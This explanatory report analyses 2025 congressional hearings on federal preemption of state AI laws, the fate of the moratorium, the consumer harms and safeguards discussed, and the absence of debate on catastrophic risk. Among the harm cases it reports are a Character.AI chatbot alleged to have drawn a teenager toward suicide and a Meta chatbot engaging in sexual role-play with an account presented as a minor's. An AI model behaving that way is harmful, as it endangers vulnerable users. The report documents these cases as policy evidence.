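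Kak gave no source in her spoken testimony for her estimate that about half of the proposed bills concerned deepfakes, and the share depends on how one classifies bills that cover several subjects. If she was roughly right, even fewer of the bills might burden an ordinary AI start-up, since deepfake laws mainly affect people who make or publish deceptive images and the platforms that carry them. But the remaining bills were not necessarily mild, because a single broad law in a large state can cost companies more than dozens of narrow ones.

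Evans asked Heather for data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather offered the €330,000 estimate from Europe but conceded that he knew of no good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law, saying it was "very early days". When Evans asked about the benefits of a single national rule, Heather cited a forecast that AI could add about $16 trillion to the world economy. The forecast covers AI as a whole and does not estimate how much of the gain depends on replacing state laws with a federal one.

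Much of the argument relied on Colorado's law because it was the broadest in the country. The version Polis signed in 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers also had to assess a system's effects and tell people when it was helping to make decisions about them. Kak accurately described the disclosures and impact assessments but left out the duty of care, the part most likely to lead to disputes over liability.

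Nobody could cite the law's effects in May 2025 because it was not due to take effect until February 2026. Polis called a special legislative session in August 2025. Legislators failed to agree on a replacement and postponed the law to 30 June 2026 so they could keep working on it. The delay supports Thierer's claim that the law's supporters found it hard to put into practice. It also shows that a state responded to complaints from businesses before the law had cost them much, and without a federal ban.

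### Would a pause make Congress act?

Obernolte predicted that a moratorium would speed up negotiations and Trahan predicted that it would cause more delay, but neither prediction was directly tested. The House passed the reconciliation bill by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the provision so that states wanting a share of new broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who withdrew her support after a day or two.

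On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, and some senators who disliked this provision still wanted a national standard. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill later that year and failed again.

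President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. In the order, Trump criticized Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so companies still had to follow state rules unless a court blocked them.

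States kept passing AI laws. Newsom, whose earlier veto Thierer had praised, signed a narrower California law on the safety of the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York adopted its own soon afterward. By the time Obernolte and Trahan published their joint draft on 4 June 2026, Illinois had one too. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the draft would "federalize" all three laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the draft, state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting federal standards.

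The draft is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Its three-year preemption would not cover state rules on using or deploying AI models, so states could still regulate software that screens tenants or reviews insurance claims. They would lose some rules on developers, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

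Critics objected even to this exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempts. He thought state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more than the draft.

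Bilirakis's subcommittee held a further hearing on 30 June 2026. On 23 July, House members introduced a separate bipartisan bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, though McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might not be quick.

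These events fit Trahan's prediction better than Obernolte's. Congress produced its most detailed bipartisan proposal after the moratorium failed, and part of that proposal's content came from state laws. The comparison is imperfect because AI also advanced quickly between the two proposals, which alone would have put pressure on Congress. Obernolte can also fairly reply that leaving the states free to act had not produced a federal law either.

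Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Bilirakis will then lose the chair, and any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress will have to start again. The new majority can decide which AI bills get a hearing and a vote, but to enact them it will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

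## How much attention safety received

Speakers discussed AI's dangers often in May but only occasionally in February. Nearly all the dangers they described were consumer harms, meaning injuries to individuals from AI products in use. Neither hearing included a debate on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of human control.

In the House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript for May, speakers gave ten examples in which they linked a particular person, company or public body, named or described, to harm or a near miss from an AI system. Kak gave six, Veasey two, and Castor and Schrier one each. Republicans and industry witnesses gave none. The count covers only spoken remarks and credits each example to the first speaker to describe it.

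Some Republicans also raised risks. Laurel Lee said Congress had to protect the public from "real risks", and Cliff Bentz worried that companies would pay for their huge investments by taking advantage of consumers. Both spoke in general terms and gave no specific cases.

### The cases

Three speakers discussed the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando. He died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Kak described the case in her opening statement, and Castor and Soto, who both represent Florida, brought it up later. Kak said the chatbot had "lured" him to his death. His mother had made that claim in a lawsuit, and no court had yet ruled on it.

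Castor also cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in which one of Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with a test account that the newspaper ran and presented as a 14-year-old girl's. The test showed that Meta's safeguards could fail, but not how often real children received such replies.

Kak also described a grandmother in Texas who got a call asking for bail money in a voice just like her grandson's. Only a suspicious bank teller stopped the scam. Two other examples involved software that state agencies ran years before ChatGPT. Arkansas's system cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people, and Michigan's falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Kak used these two cases to argue that some of the worst harm comes from software that people never choose to use.

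Veasey spent his whole turn on facial recognition. He began with the New Orleans police cameras and said the city should disclose how many people had been falsely arrested. He also described his own trouble with CLEAR, a company that checks travelers' identities at airports. Kak gave another example, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system had repeatedly mistaken innocent shoppers for suspects.

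Schrier, a pediatrician, gave the longest list of dangers. It included AI-generated child sexual abuse material, automated denials of insurance claims at UnitedHealthcare, and overreliance on AI to read X-rays when no standards existed for children's scans.

Much less of the February hearing was about danger, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript. Veasey warned that without protective measures AI would be more dangerous than social media, and he asked Reynolds how Congress should respond to cyberattacks on manufacturers. She said the threat was growing but proposed only more research and a bipartisan approach. Evans raised the risk of relying on Chinese-made port cranes. When Fry asked about bias, Kinder said Autodesk largely avoided it by training its systems on narrow manufacturing data.

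### Whether existing law is enough

Thierer and Heather accepted that AI could hurt people but said existing law already dealt with such harm. *Adam Thierer Testimony* also lists product recalls and liability for defective products, beyond the laws Thierer named aloud. Heather wanted regulators to look at products and their results, regardless of the technology behind them. Joyce gave the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already oversees algorithms in medical devices.

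Evans, a former police officer who said he had probably arrested more child abusers than anyone else in the room, used his last minute to ask whether children could be kept safe under the moratorium. Thierer answered "absolutely," citing technology-neutral laws.

Setzer's death was Kak's main example of a harm that no lawsuit can remedy. "We can't bring him back," she said. She also argued that if general laws deterred companies enough, they would not be releasing so many similar products. She wanted rules to stop companies from building the most dangerous ones.

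Some of Kak's examples support Thierer's case. The FTC acted against Rite Aid under its general power over unfair practices, and it used an existing children's privacy law against Amazon for keeping Alexa recordings of children's voices. On the day of the hearing, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the Setzer lawsuit to go ahead, including ordinary claims of negligence and defective design.

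But these remedies came late. The Setzer family settled their case in January 2026, almost two years after their son's death. In 2022, about seven years after wrongly accusing people of fraud, Michigan agreed to pay them $20 million. Existing law can punish a company or compensate a victim, but it is less useful for preventing harm because it seldom specifies in advance what a developer should build differently.

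The gap is clearest with chatbots. One of Kak's proposals was to require chatbots to remind teenagers that they are talking to a machine. General laws against child abuse do not require this. New York adopted a law requiring such reminders the same month, and California followed in October. The moratorium would probably have stopped both states from enforcing these rules, so Thierer's assurance to Evans was too broad.

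### What Bilirakis said about risk

Bilirakis devoted one sentence of his May opening statement to the dangers of AI, saying that like any technology it "can be weaponized when it is in the wrong hands". He then turned to the laws that already protect consumers. He did not mention Setzer, though the boy was from his state.

He did ask one question about safeguards. He wanted to know how investors and start-ups were dealing with AI's risks, and how government could work with them. Bhargava said his firm made four checks before investing:

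- what data a company trains its models on, and how it collects and filters the data
- how it trains the models
- how the models' output holds up under stress tests
- what harm the founders think their product could cause, which they must put in writing

These are sensible questions, but a firm that profits from its investments has reasons to approve them. Nobody asked Bhargava whether the checks had ever led General Catalyst to turn a company down.

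In February, Bilirakis asked Kinder how Autodesk protected AI systems in factories from cyberattacks. Kinder described secure programming, encryption, controls on who can use the software, and continual checks for weaknesses. Bilirakis thanked him and moved on. He did not return to the subject in May, although as chairman he could have.

He was more definite about children's safety. Castor said in February that the committee had approved bills on children's online safety and privacy in the previous Congress, but that neither had become law. "We are going to get it done this year," Bilirakis replied. "Top priority." In May he promised that the committee would do "a lot of good things for our kids" over the following 18 months, and Schrier complained that the Kids Online Safety Act had still not reached the House floor.

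He missed his first deadline. In December 2025 he introduced his own version of the act, and the subcommittee approved it along with other children's bills. His version left out the Senate bill's duty of care, which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps against specified harms to minors. His bill would also have overridden state laws on the same subject. Castor and other Democrats objected that it was too weak, and no version became law that year. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Bilirakis called a major accomplishment. It protects both children and adults, but only from the publication of intimate images.

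### The safeguards discussed

Witnesses and members discussed several ways to make AI safer, mostly in May.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Developers publish a system's purpose, limits and training data | Bhargava, as a federal requirement if kept minimal |
| Red teaming | Testers try to make a system do something harmful | Bhargava, as part of federal guidelines |
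| Audits | Reviewers examine how an algorithm works and performs | Bhargava, as an industry practice |
| Impact assessments | Companies check a system's errors and its effects on people | Kak, as a legal duty |
| NIST standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance on managing risk | Thierer, as voluntary guidance, in reply to Lee |
| Bans on specific uses | The law keeps the most harmful products off the market | Kak |

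Although their roles at the hearing suggested less agreement, Bhargava and Kak both wanted developers to disclose more and test their systems. *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava* (2025) describes model cards, audits and red teaming only as industry best practice, but Bhargava told Lee that Congress could make disclosures compulsory. Kak wanted disclosure throughout the supply chain. She said small firms that build on a large company's model often get blamed when something goes wrong but lack the information to find out why.

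They differed more over who should write the rules. Bhargava wanted industry closely involved, while Kak wanted limits that companies could not negotiate away. Guthrie ruled out the strictest approach, in which an agency like the FDA would approve an algorithm before release, because China would be "turning them out" in the meantime. Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee suggested a voluntary federal label for safe and reliable AI. Thierer said the House task force's report had good ideas of that kind, but he did not say what the label should cover.

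The hearing covered these safeguards only in general terms, and nobody worked out the details that would make them effective, such as which models need testing, who tests them, and what happens when a model fails. Red teaming can reveal whether a chatbot gives a child harmful advice or whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but the two require very different tests.

### Catastrophic risk

The words "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the spoken record for May. Kak used the word "superintelligence" once, when she questioned the industry's promise that it would cure cancer. Heather came closer to the subject when he warned that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers could expose technical knowledge and so "enable misuse of powerful AI systems". He gave this as a reason to require less disclosure. He did not mention that, under drafts of the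 code, developers would also assess the risks of biological weapons and loss of human control.

Thierer praised Newsom's veto of a California AI bill, identified as SB 1047 in a letter from congressional Democrats that he cites. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties and other severe harm, but neither he nor any member told the hearing what it was for. Neither his written testimony nor Bhargava's discusses catastrophic risk. To support a point about lost economic growth, Thierer cites research on whether advanced AI could make growth explosive. AI powerful enough to do that would raise safety questions well beyond those of ordinary software.

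In February, Obernolte and Oxman praised a proposed federal center for AI "advancement and reliability", which would develop ways to measure and test AI systems. They described it as a partnership between government and industry and did not say which dangers it should test for. Near the end of the hearing, Kat Cammack said she was glad it was not "a doomsdayer conversation".

The written record for May is broader, with 38 letters, statements and articles, as well as the witnesses' answers to questions sent after the hearing. Three of the letters came from Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that had sponsored SB 1047; Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI; and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. No member mentioned them aloud. Both submissions in the February record came from the National Association of Manufacturers.

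The subcommittee's remit partly explains this. It handles consumer protection and commerce, so scams and children's apps are its normal business. According to the R Street Institute, the committee's memo for the May hearing focused on Europe's AI Act and the patchwork of state laws. But members went beyond that remit to discuss policing, cancer research, energy and competition with China. The moratorium they were debating also covered state laws on catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan, who both sit on the subcommittee, included duties on catastrophic risk in their joint draft a year later.

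The choice of witnesses explains more. None of the eight people who testified at the two hearings specialized in catastrophic risk. The three who opposed state rules in May had little reason to raise the strongest case for regulating the largest developers. R Street Institute's news report *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* identified Kak as the Democrats' witness, and her institute concentrates on corporate power and current harms. Both parties therefore helped keep catastrophic risk out of the hearings.

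Members could still have raised safety themselves, for example when Bhargava named Anthropic among the companies that had passed his firm's checks. The next day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Another House hearing five weeks later supports the explanation based on witnesses. The committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, whose remit is even further from AI safety, held the hearing. The opening remarks described AI as "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century" and included a call for tighter export controls (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). But the witnesses included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group concerned with superintelligence. Members of both parties asked about very advanced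 AI, and Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country could lose control of it.
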